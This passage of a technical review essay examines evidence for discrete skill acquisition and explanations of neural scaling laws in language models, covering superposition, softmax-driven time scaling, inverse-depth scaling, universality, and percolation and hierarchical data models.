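Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for predictions that depend on several skills. They split the loss by example, so that every token has its own curve, and then split each of these curves by direction in the space of weights. Between two checkpoints the weights move by some amount Δθ, and this movement can be divided into parts along fixed directions at right angles to one another. To a first approximation, the movement along direction b changes the loss on token x by

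⟨∇L(x), b⟩ · ⟨Δθ, b⟩

where the angle brackets stand for dot products. The first factor is the slope of the loss on x in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved. Adding a correction for curvature and summing over training gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues then cluster the curves for one direction at a time, so the same token can belong to several clusters. For the directions, they use those in which the loss surface curves most, computed at regular intervals during training.

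They tested the method on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The task involves four digit positions and one less visible skill, carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering the tokens by their whole loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but not carrying. Only 51% of the tokens in the best cluster involved a carry. When they also split the loss by direction, that share rose to 97%, and the best cluster contained 74% of the carries counted in the comparison. Some of this improvement may come from having many directions to choose from, because random directions also produced a cluster with 90% carries.

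The choice of direction mattered more for finding late changes. The average loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps, and Kangaslahti and colleagues called a breakthrough hidden if it came after that. About 36% of the clusters from high-curvature directions had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 3% of those from random directions and none of those from whole loss curves. So grouping examples was not enough to expose jumps that the average hides. However, the definition is generous because it places the breakthrough where a curve's slope changes most, and every curve has such a point, even one that bends only gently.

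They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions along which the loss fell overall, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for nouns that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking items in lists, as if learning one pattern temporarily interfered with the other.

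These are the best signs so far of step-like learning beneath a smooth loss curve in a model of ordinary text. But the total loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Only the share of the loss that the calculation assigns to one direction jumps, which doesn't show that the model suddenly became able to predict those tokens. An intervention could test whether the direction matters for a skill such as carrying. If carrying depends on movement along one direction, undoing that movement in the finished network should make it worse at sums with carries but not at other sums. The method for finding these jumps would also take substantial computing resources to apply to large models, because it needs the curvature of the loss and closely spaced checkpoints.

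### Whether models learn in the same order

The quantization model also predicts that all well-trained networks work through the same list of skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the Domino model, tested this in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* They used tasks they designed instead of skills discovered in the network. There were 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a capital city, and 38 composite ones, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They tested checkpoints of ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first exceeded a fixed accuracy on each task.

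The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, which fits the early formation of induction heads. Changes of letter case followed, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is strong agreement for models that came from different developers and trained on different text.

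However, the agreement depends on how one defines the time at which a skill is learned. When Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score on the task, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and to below 0.1 for some pairs of models. They argue that the fixed threshold is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. This is reasonable, but the time at which a model passes a fixed threshold depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on when the model learns it. Suppose a model's accuracy rises as 1 − e^(−t) on one task and as 0.85(1 − e^(−t)) on another. The model learns both at the same rate, yet it passes 80% at t = 1.6 on the first and at t = 2.8 on the second. Models that have only the difficulty of tasks in common would therefore also seem to learn them in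 the same order.

The results on composite tasks are mixed as well. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one component, and in three before both. The last three cases all involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composite versions use a single word, so these exceptions may reflect the tests more than the models. Networks also may not divide a task into the same components that people do.

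Liu and colleagues also found that tasks with similar internal representations had similar learning curves. They represented each task as a vector by averaging a model's activations, or the outputs of a few influential attention heads, while it answered correctly. Using the similarity between these vectors and the curves of the other tasks, they reconstructed the curves of held-out composite tasks with an average squared correlation of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most learning curves rise and level off, so even unrelated ones correlate. The method also can't forecast an ability before it exists, since the vectors come from correct answers.

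The study supports the conjecture that models learn skills in a common order, but it doesn't test the conjecture that skills come in discrete units. Liu and colleagues deliberately measured when tasks cross a threshold, not how sharply, and skills that develop gradually could also cross it in a common order. They also didn't relate the order to how often the training text requires each skill, and the scaling exponent depends on that frequency.

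### A number-naming network rebuilt from candidate quanta

Minniti and colleagues went further and tried to rebuild a network from its quanta. They trained a three-layer transformer with 29,196 parameters on just 300 numbers to turn digits into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". The task's rules are known and compact, which makes the results of the search for quanta easier to interpret.

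The search starts from the effect of training on single predictions. For every prediction e and every interval t between checkpoints, they calculated how much the update from the whole training set would help that prediction through a given layer. To first order, this is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients, one for the loss on e and one for the average loss. They then approximated the resulting table of numbers by a sum:

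P(e, t) ≈ a₁(e)ρ₁(t) + a₂(e)ρ₂(t) + …

Each term is a candidate quantum. The factor a(e) is 1 if the prediction uses the quantum and 0 if it doesn't, while ρ(t), which is never negative, shows when training improved the quantum. Terms were added until the next one would have explained less than 3% of a layer's variation, which left 13 candidates. Three of these developed almost entirely in the first interval, and the others developed in separate bursts between about 250 and 1,500 steps. The procedure didn't force the time curves to look like steps, so these bursts are some evidence for sudden acquisition.

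The division of predictions into users and non-users, however, was an assumption, and it made the fit worse. The 13 terms explained 45% to 53% of the variation on new examples, depending on the layer, while 13 terms without the restrictions on a and ρ explained 75% to 79%. About a fifth of the total effect was negative, meaning that an update made a prediction worse, and the restricted terms can't represent that.

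Minniti and colleagues next trained a replacement model in which each candidate controls three small units called writers, each of which adds a fixed direction to the network's activations when active. The replacement had 35.7% as many parameters as the original and chose the same next word 84.7% of the time when both received the correct preceding words. Small disagreements add up over the several words of a number's name, so the replacement named only 45.7% of new numbers completely correctly, compared with 70.3% for the original.

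To see whether the units had a readable meaning, they looked for the best description of each one using one or two known properties, such as "the previous word was *hundred*". They scored the descriptions on new examples by F1, which combines how often the unit is active when the description applies with the share of the unit's activations that the description covers. Of the 39 writers, 23 scored above 0.7, but only 6 of the 13 candidate quanta did, even though the theory is about quanta. No writer corresponded clearly to handling zeros inside a number, as in 3002. The original network may handle them through a mechanism spread over many parts, which the method would miss.

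The order of acquisition roughly agreed with the priority rule from the previous section. Candidates that developed later tended to have a lower ratio of demand to complexity, with rank correlations between −0.74 and −0.78. Minniti and colleagues estimated complexity only crudely, by how many parts of the network an update spread across, and all the correlations come from a single training run. They present the result as a consistency check.

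Minniti and colleagues tested the replacement by deleting the four channels through which it passes information between candidates, which lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points. This shows that the channels matter in the replacement, but not that the original network contains them. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether the units recur across training runs or whether interventions on the replacement reflect mechanisms in the original.

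### Skills that share weights

Even if quanta exist as functions, they need not occupy separate parts of a network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark argue in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that skills are non-local, meaning that a network does not confine each skill to its own components. Minniti and colleagues allow for this by letting quanta overlap or share parameters, as long as one can still track what each contributes to the output.

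If quanta share weights, a quantum can still be a unit of function, but its connections to scaling laws and circuits are weaker. The derivation of the parameter exponent assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. With shared weights, no single quantum has a definite size, and the derivation works only if the average number of parameters per quantum stays constant as the number of quanta grows. Shared weights also make gradients overlap even when two predictions use different skills, which would blur the clusters. And if removing the components behind one skill damages others, the rise in loss no longer measures how much that skill contributes.

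### Are clusters, acquisition events and circuits the same units?

The methods look for different things, and in each case the number of units depends on a choice by the researchers.

| Method | What counts as a unit | What the number of units depends on | Intervention on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering | Predictions with similar gradients | The number of clusters requested | None |
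| Loss split by direction | Predictions whose loss changes together along one direction | The number of directions and the minimum cluster size | None |
| Order of learning | A task that people designed | The list of tasks | None |
| Number naming | Predictions that training improves together | The 3% cut-off | Only in the replacement model |

The better-understood cases suggest that a behavioural cluster, an acquisition event and a circuit often don't coincide. In the network that learned modular addition, accuracy on unseen pairs jumped once, but the mechanism used five key frequencies, so the skill could count as one quantum or five. In the larger models that Xu followed, induction persisted while the heads that performed it changed. In Kangaslahti and colleagues' addition model, carrying has a cluster and a candidate acquisition event but no identified circuit.

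A researcher could test for a common unit by training a small language model several times with different seeds and saving closely spaced checkpoints. They would group predictions by their gradients at the end of training, without looking at the loss curves, and then check whether the loss on new members of each group drops at a single time. For each group, they would also need to find components whose removal raises the group's loss by about the size of the earlier drop and has little effect on other groups. Preventing those components from forming should prevent the drop. The groups should also reappear in the other runs and persist when the number of clusters changes.

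Only then would group sizes be sound estimates of p_k, and their slope a real prediction of the scaling exponent. If the functions reappear but their components differ from run to run, quanta could still help describe behaviour and the order of learning, but finding circuits would not by itself reveal how many quanta there are. If the drops are gradual declines however finely the researcher divides the predictions, the discrete units were probably a product of the clustering.

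## Can scaling laws arise without separately learned skills?

The quantization model derives a scaling exponent from how often predictions need each skill. If nobody can find discrete skills in a language model, that derivation has no support, but the exponent still needs an explanation. One rival view is that exponents come from general properties of networks and training, and would be much the same even if skill frequencies were different. Jeff Gore's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and collaborators have proposed separate mechanisms for scaling with width, training time and depth. Their explanation for width uses superposition, a concept from mechanistic interpretability.

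### Interference between features

A network's width (m in this section) is the number of activations it holds for each token. A language model uses at most a few thousand activations to represent more than 50,000 tokens and an unknown number of more abstract features. The directions that represent these tokens and features overlap by an amount that depends on m.

Take two vectors of length one, w and u, that point in random directions in m dimensions. Rotate the coordinates so that w = (1, 0, …, 0). The overlap w · u is then simply u₁, the first coordinate of u. Since u has length one, u₁² + u₂² + … + u_m² = 1. No coordinate is special, so each of the m terms has the same average, and

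⟨(w · u)²⟩ = 1/m

At a width of m = 768, the typical overlap is √(1/768), or about 0.036. The interference between features is proportional to this overlap, so if the loss grows as the square of the interference, the loss falls as 1/m.

Trained directions aren't random, but they can't overlap much less than random ones do. For any ν unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between two of them is at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)). For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, this bound is 0.00098, while the average squared overlap between random directions is 0.001.

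Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the idea on small networks trained to compress thousands of features into m activations and then reconstruct them. They set the frequency of each feature and separately used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to zero. A reversed version pulls every vector towards length one, so the network keeps all the features and their vectors overlap.

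With weak superposition, a network of width m represents roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. If the feature frequencies follow p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), the loss from the dropped features falls as m^(−α). This is the quantization model's argument with features in place of quanta, and it works only if the frequencies follow a power law. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies declined as a power law, exponentially or linearly. It was also lower than with weak superposition at the same width.

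Very unequal frequencies are an exception. Only about m²/2 vectors can have small overlaps with one another, and the remaining features interfere more. In the experiments, the exponent was close to 1 or 2α, whichever was larger. Liu and colleagues can explain the two extremes but not the switch between them. Token frequencies in text correspond to an α near zero, well inside the range where the exponent is 1.

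They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the mean squared overlap of these vectors was roughly 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

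The overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because an untrained network's random vectors would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The exponents are more informative, but wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so a fit to width alone includes the effect of depth. A direct test of the mechanism would be to vary the amount of superposition in a language model of fixed width and check whether the loss changes as predicted. Liu and colleagues did this only in their small networks.

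### A one-third power from softmax

The last layer of a language model gives every token a score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. To make one token nearly certain, the network has to put that token's score far above the others. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the slow improvement of language models during training to this requirement.

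A simplified case with two candidate tokens shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the network already ranks the candidates correctly and only has to learn how far apart to put their scores. Let the difference between the scores be βg, where g varies from one prediction to the next and β is a common scale that increases during training. The loss on one prediction is ln(1 + e^(−βg)), which falls exponentially as β grows. The loss remains noticeable only for predictions where g is less than about 1/β, and the share of such predictions is proportional to 1/β. The average loss is therefore c/β for some constant c.

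Gradient descent changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, c/β². So

dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², which gives β ∝ t^(1/3) and an excess loss ∝ 1/β ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps so far, so it is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. Liu and colleagues derive the same result for any number of candidates, and their derivation does not depend on the frequency of skills.

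The law holds only when the target probabilities are peaked, meaning that a few tokens receive most of the probability, and β is already large but still far below its final value. In single-layer networks with flat target probabilities, the loss fell almost exponentially instead. With peaked targets, the one-third power appeared in single-layer networks, deeper networks, networks trained on power-law data, and a classifier of handwritten digits.

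Language seems to meet the first condition. The Chinchilla fit puts the unpredictability of the next token at no more than 1.69. To give probabilities this sharply peaked, random scores would need a standard deviation of 6.87, which is above the value of about 4.55 where the peaked regime begins. Liu and colleagues subtracted a fitted constant from the loss of each Pythia model. The remaining loss fell with exponents close to one third, and the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. OLMo models behaved similarly.

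The mechanism behind the later part of those curves is uncertain. In Pythia, the spread of the scores, which stands in for β, at first grew roughly as t^(1/3), then stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. In the derivation, the loss falls because β grows, so the derivation can't explain this stretch. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks with weight decay and suggest that the weights were still rotating towards the right directions. They have a heuristic argument for why rotation should give the same exponent, but no derivation.

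### Layers that average out their errors

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the activations it receives. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a network could use extra layers. The layers could build increasingly abstract features, follow a smooth path in finer steps, or all make similar but imperfect estimates whose errors partly cancel.

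If ℓ now stands for depth and each of the ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size σ/ℓ, the variances add up to ℓ × σ²/ℓ² = σ²/ℓ. Near the best possible output, the loss grows as the square of the deviation, so the excess loss from limited depth falls as 1/ℓ. For a smooth path, each step has an error of order 1/ℓ², and the same sum gives an excess loss of order 1/ℓ³. If the layers build abstractions, the exponent may depend heavily on the data.

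The middle layers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model turned the activations by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the remaining tokens were the first in their documents. The average angle per layer was smaller in deeper Pythia models, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. Successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path. A fit to the Chinchilla models, with separate terms for width, depth and data, gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, far below 3.

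This evidence favours averaging but doesn't establish it. When Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a smooth process, the depth exponent started near 1 and approached 3 only as training converged. With sharply peaked targets, the exponent was still close to 1 at the end of their runs. An exponent of 1 could therefore also come from a smooth process in an undertrained network.

Layers must do more than average, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups with different functions and that averaging happens within each group. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, they corrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about the tower's location, then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring activations in either of two groups of layers helped recover the answer, "Seattle". The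 earlier group seems to gather information about the Space Needle, and the later one to extract the city. If extra layers mainly enlarge such groups, circuits are compatible with the 1/ℓ law, but the evidence from this experiment is a single example.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* that layers behave alike because softmax attention lets every layer focus on the relevant tokens. Their networks had to find the items in the context that best matched a query and copy their labels, which is a version of the second half of what an induction head does. In the harder task, the answer was the average of the two best matches. With softmax attention, the loss fell towards a floor roughly as 1/ℓ for every data distribution they tried, but with linear attention it stopped improving after one or two layers.

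Part of this result follows from the design. In the main experiments, every layer reads the same unchanged context, so the output is exactly an average of ℓ separate predictions. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between predictions. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs in versions closer to an ordinary transformer, but they tested only artificial tasks and say the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

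### One formula with fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add the three effects together:

L = c_t/t^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + E

E is again the loss of an ideal model. The three coefficients c_t, c_m and c_ℓ depend on the data and the architecture, and researchers have to fit them. Liu and Gore borrow the term "universality class" from physics, where different materials can share the same exponents near a critical point even though their critical temperatures differ. They hypothesize that present language models form such a class. In physics the shared exponents describe a phase transition, but Liu and Gore's theory has no critical point, so using the term doesn't introduce abrupt changes into the theory.

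The formula determines the best shape for a network. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so making it 1% wider costs twice as many parameters as making it 1% deeper. At the best shape, the width term must therefore be twice the depth term, which gives

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

This ratio doesn't depend on network size, so width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). If the network sees each token once, with a constant learning rate and batch size, t is proportional to D. The result is the Chinchilla formula with a = b = 1/3. The compute exponent ab/(a+b) is then 1/6, so the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

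In the fit to the Chinchilla models, the best ratio of width to depth is about 64. Under the formula, doubling or halving that ratio raises the excess loss by only about 3% when the compute is otherwise allocated well. This would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape hardly matters.

### How well the exponents fit

Liu and Gore mostly hold the exponents fixed and fit the coefficients. As a check, they also let the exponents vary:

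| Model family | Resource | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 in four models |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Farseer is a family of models that another team trained to study scaling laws. The models' width is always proportional to their depth, so they can be used to test the combined law for parameters but not the separate terms for width and depth.

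The agreement is good for a theory that doesn't adjust its exponents, although the Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors below 1 and the Farseer parameter exponent is about three standard errors below one third. Liu and Gore warn that Pythia's limited range of model sizes makes its evidence on width and depth less conclusive than its evidence on time. They fitted the width, depth and constant terms to only six Pythia models.

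Two choices in the analysis also favour the formula. Liu and Gore left out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, arguing that these networks had trained too little for the law to apply. That is reasonable, but they chose how many runs to drop by minimising the uncertainty of the fixed-exponent fit, which tends to keep the runs that fit best. The C^(−1/6) law also matches the best loss at each level of compute almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9995 for Chinchilla, but this is not an independent test because they estimated those best losses by fitting curves that already assume the one-third powers.

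The theory also does not explain what determines the coefficients, and much of the practical advice depends on them. For example, the best number of training tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, where c_D and c_N are the coefficients of the data and parameter terms. The fits give a value of about 60 for Pythia (with an uncertainty of 38), 36 for Chinchilla and 21 for Farseer.

### A time exponent of one

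Superposition may affect the speed of training as well as the final loss. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce 1,024 features, each multiplied by a fixed number. When the network had room for every feature and all the features mattered equally, the loss fell as t^(−α/(1+α)), with the same exponent as the quantization model gives for training steps. When a narrow layer forced the features to overlap, the loss in the middle of training fell roughly as 1/t, whatever the feature frequencies. For α = 0.1, the overlap increased the size of the exponent from about 0.09 to about 1.

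This exponent, close to 1, differs from one third. Ten times as much training cuts the excess loss to 10% with an exponent of 1, but only to 46% with one third. The two results are compatible because the one-third law depends on softmax, and Chen and colleagues used squared error without softmax. Liu and Gore cite the work as preliminary evidence of another universality class. But Chen and colleagues also suggest that superposition speeds up the training of large language models in this way, and the Pythia curves, with exponents near one third, show no sign of it. Chen and colleagues also can't explain why their exponent is close to 1. Training a small network with both superposition and a softmax output would show which exponent applies.

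Their experiments bear more directly on whether networks learn skills separately. Without superposition, the network learned features one by one in order of frequency, and by t = 1,000 it had learned about 400 of them. With superposition, the loss on all 1,024 features fell together. If language models worked this way, they would not learn features in sequence, and a smooth loss curve would not require hidden steps. However, the design encourages this outcome, because a fixed random projection gives rare features as much room as common ones. Language models also acquire tasks in a fairly consistent order, as the tests on ten open models showed. Both findings could be true, because a task may depend on many features.

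### The case for exponents that follow the data

The older view is that networks inherit their power laws from power laws in the data. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) derived this for a simplified statistical model. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) goes further and predicts the data exponent of language models from two measured properties of text, with no free parameters. It reports a close match for GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia text. This suggests that the exponents depend on the text rather than being fixed.

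According to Liu and Gore, that theory gives data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19. They accept that this range matches the early training of language models, but argue that the loss later falls more steeply, with an exponent near one third. In their account, the structure of the data determines how fast the loss falls at first, while the network's predictions are still fairly flat, and softmax determines it once the predictions become peaked.

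This reconciliation is plausible, but the fit of each theory to its own curves isn't enough to establish it. The two sides also describe slightly different things. Data-based theories usually predict how low the loss can go on a limited sample of text, while the one-third law describes progress during a single pass through fresh text. A fair test would train the same architecture on texts with different statistics, long enough to reach the peaked regime. If the late exponents converge on one third, the data affect only the coefficients. If the exponents continue to differ as data-based theories predict from the text statistics, the universality hypothesis is wrong for those models.

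### No individual circuits and no jumps

The universality hypothesis does well on two of the four tests for a joint theory. Researchers can measure overlaps between features without using the loss, and the exponents follow from general arguments with no adjustable constant. Researchers do not know whether interventions on a real language model would support the superposition mechanism.

Every term in the formula falls smoothly, so it predicts no abrupt change. The fits also leave out the earliest part of training, when induction heads form, the best-known abrupt change. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads in Pythia form after about 400 of its 143,000 training steps. A bump in the loss curve that early could pass without affecting the later power law.

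The formula also leaves out individual circuits. It uses only averages and totals, such as the mean overlap between features and the number of layers. This isn't a flaw in itself, since statistical mechanics doesn't track single molecules either, but it means the formula is no better than an ordinary scaling law at predicting a network's abilities.

The superposition mechanism might still explain why the in-context learning score stays nearly constant across model sizes, a puzzle from the study of circuits. If interference in the output layer of a narrow network adds about as much loss at the 500th token as at the 50th, widening the network lowers both losses about equally and leaves the score, which is the difference between them, nearly unchanged. Researchers could check this with existing models by fitting the width term separately at each token position. If its coefficient c_m differs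 substantially between the 50th and 500th tokens, interference can't be the reason the score stays constant.

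## Does the structure of the data explain both the smooth curve and the sudden steps?

The quantization model assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law but doesn't explain why. The reason might lie in the data. Text may break up into regions of very unequal size, which percolation theory describes, or into nested parts, which artificial grammars describe. Either structure could produce a power law along with thresholds at which a network learns something new. Liu and Gore would expect such structure to change mainly the coefficients of a scaling law, not its exponents.

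### Clusters from random links

Percolation theory studies what happens when links form at random among a very large number of points. Suppose that each point has z neighbours and that each possible link exists with probability p. Start at one point and follow the links outward. Every point reached this way has z − 1 further neighbours, so it leads on average to R = p(z − 1) new points. If loops are rare, the average size of the cluster around the starting point is about

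1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The sum is 10 points for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at R = 1. Above that threshold, a giant cluster appears that contains a fixed fraction of all the points, however many there are.

This is a continuous phase transition in the physicist's sense. The control parameter is p, and the order parameter is the giant cluster's share of the points, which grows from zero as p rises past the threshold. At the threshold, clusters of every size occur. On a grid with six or more dimensions, the number of clusters with s points falls as s^(−5/2). Below the threshold, large clusters are exponentially rare.

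### Separate skills or one surface

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) applies this theory to the inputs of a neural network. Brill pictures all possible inputs on a grid, with similar ones next to each other, and links two neighbours if the same function gives the right output for both. Writing a sonnet and choosing a chess move need different functions, so they belong to different clusters. The way a computer encodes its inputs has little to do with what they mean, so Brill treats the links as random.

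At or below the threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters, and each cluster's function is a quantum. Brill calculates that the size of the k-th largest cluster falls as k^(−2), so α = 1. The excess loss then falls as 1/M, where M is the network's capacity (the number of independent quantities it can adjust), and as D^(−1/2), where D is the number of training examples.

Above the threshold, the giant cluster dominates and the network has essentially one function to learn. Brill identifies this case with an older theory by Sharma and Kaplan, in which the data lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, with d dimensions. The network approximates the function piece by piece. If M pieces cover the surface, each is about M^(−1/d) wide. If the approximation is constant on each piece, the error is proportional to this width, so the squared error falls as M^(−2/d). If the pieces can slope and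 the function is smooth, the squared error falls as M^(−4/d). In that second case, the exponent is 1 for a surface with four dimensions and 0.1 for one with forty. This theory can explain small exponents without skills or steps, because each new piece only refines the approximation on the same surface.

The theory covers both kinds of smooth scaling but explains less about sudden abilities. A network can learn many clusters gradually and in parallel, so even a prediction that depends on a single cluster may improve smoothly. The threshold also separates two kinds of data rather than two stages of learning, because p doesn't change while a network trains. Brill argues that real data sets lie near the threshold because people choose tasks that are learnable. A network could only memorise data far below the threshold, and it would learn extremely slowly from data far above it because d would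 be so large. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement of where real data sets lie.

The calculation of α also looks doubtful. Brill ranks clusters using the probability that a random point belongs to a cluster of at least s points, which falls as s^(−1/2). This counts each cluster once for every point in it. If each cluster counts only once, the number with at least s points falls as s^(−3/2), and the size of the k-th largest falls only as k^(−2/3). Small clusters then hold nearly all the points, and learning the largest ones would hardly reduce the loss. This problem can't show up in Brill's simulations because they grow each cluster from a random starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way.

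The simulations matched the predicted exponents, but they involved no neural network. The learner predicted each value from the nearest known example, and it received the exact distances and the identity of every cluster. For language models, the predicted data exponent of 0.5 is well above the 0.28 and 0.37 from the two Chinchilla fits. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if capacity is proportional to N, and about 0.39 if capacity is proportional to width. The second value is close to the observed one, but this is weak evidence without an independent way to measure capacity.

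### A percolation threshold during training

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) use percolation to describe learning itself in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A grammar determines the order of the parts of speech, and further constraints determine which words can go together, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The network had to generate sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words. It trained on new text at every step, so it could not improve simply by training on the same sentences repeatedly.

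Learning had three phases. The network first learned the grammar, in about 100 steps, and its attention patterns came to reflect sentence structure. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and the loss dropped. Unscrambling improved shortly afterwards, but the network was still little better than chance at matching entities with descriptive properties. In the third phase, its accuracy at this matching began to grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and reached 30% to 35%. Memorising the pairs in the training text could have given at most about 20%, so the network had begun to infer pairs it had not seen.

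Percolation suggests how it could do so. Treat every entity and property as a point, and every pair in the training text as a link. If the text describes a man as tall and as walking, and a lawyer as tall, then a path connects "lawyer" to "walking", and the network might infer that lawyers walk. With few links, such paths are short and rare. If each possible link exists with probability p, an entity leads to p × (number of properties) properties, and each of those leads to p × (number of entities) entities. A giant cluster appears when the product of these two numbers reaches 1, which gives

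p_c ≈ 1/√(entities × properties)

The number of links at the threshold is then √(entities × properties), so four times as many properties should delay the change by a factor of two. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties and found this square-root dependence in the rise of the third phase. This is a success for the theory because the exponent comes from the structure of the language rather than from a fit to the learning curves.

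The square-root rule explains only one part of the learning curve. It doesn't explain the large jump at about 1,000 steps, which didn't depend on the number of descriptive properties. The number of steps needed to learn to unscramble descriptive sentences grew with the number of properties raised to an exponent of 1.5, so four times as many properties took eight times as many steps. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent.

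The theory also predicts how the threshold moves, but not where it is. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the formula gives about 4,000 links. The third phase began after roughly 10,000 batches of sentences, by which time the network had probably been trained on many more than 4,000 pairs. Either the network needs many examples to learn one link, or something else starts the rise. Counting the links it has learned would help distinguish these explanations.

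### The random hierarchy model

Theories of smooth surfaces do not easily explain how networks learn from data with many dimensions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of about ten million images with an estimated 50 effective dimensions. Learning an arbitrary function in 50 dimensions would take more than 10^20 examples. Since networks do learn from ImageNet, the task must have additional structure, and Cagnetta and colleagues propose a hierarchy of parts.

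Their random hierarchy model is an artificial grammar that works as follows:

1. Each class can be written in m different ways, and each way is a group of s symbols.
2. Each of those symbols can in turn be written as any of m groups of s lower-level symbols. The groups that can stand for the same symbol are synonyms.
3. After h levels, the result is an input of s^h symbols. The network sees only these symbols and has to name the class.

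The rules are random but fixed, and no group can come from two different symbols. A network can therefore simplify the input level by level, recognising synonyms and replacing each group with the symbol it stands for.

Synonyms give themselves away by their statistics, because they all have the same correlation with the class. The network needs enough data to tell these correlations from chance. Let v be the number of classes and also the number of symbols at each level. The differences between the true correlations have a variance of 1/(v³m^(h+1)), and the sampling noise from D examples has a variance of 1/(v²mD). The two are equal when

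D = v m^h

Each additional level therefore multiplies the data needed by m. With v = m = 10, s = 2 and h = 3, there are 100 million possible inputs, but about 10,000 examples are enough. A fourth level raises the number of possible inputs to 10^16 but the number of examples needed to only 100,000.

Deep convolutional networks, a type often used for images, closely followed this law. Networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues also swapped synonyms in the deep networks' input and measured how much the activations changed. The second layer became insensitive to these swaps at the same amount of data that the network needed to learn the task.

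Here a single calculation predicts how much data the network needs for both a change in its behaviour and a change inside it, which few other theories have done. But the experiment shows only that the two changes coincide, because nobody removed the insensitivity to see whether accuracy fell. The network also learns all the levels of this task together, so the test error drops once, in an S-shaped curve, and doesn't follow a power law.

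### From levels to a scaling law

Separate steps appear when the network has to predict the last symbol of a sequence instead of its class, a task closer to what language models do. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) summarises how the network first uses the other symbols in the last group, then the larger group above it, and so on. At the j-th step, the network can use a context of s^j symbols.

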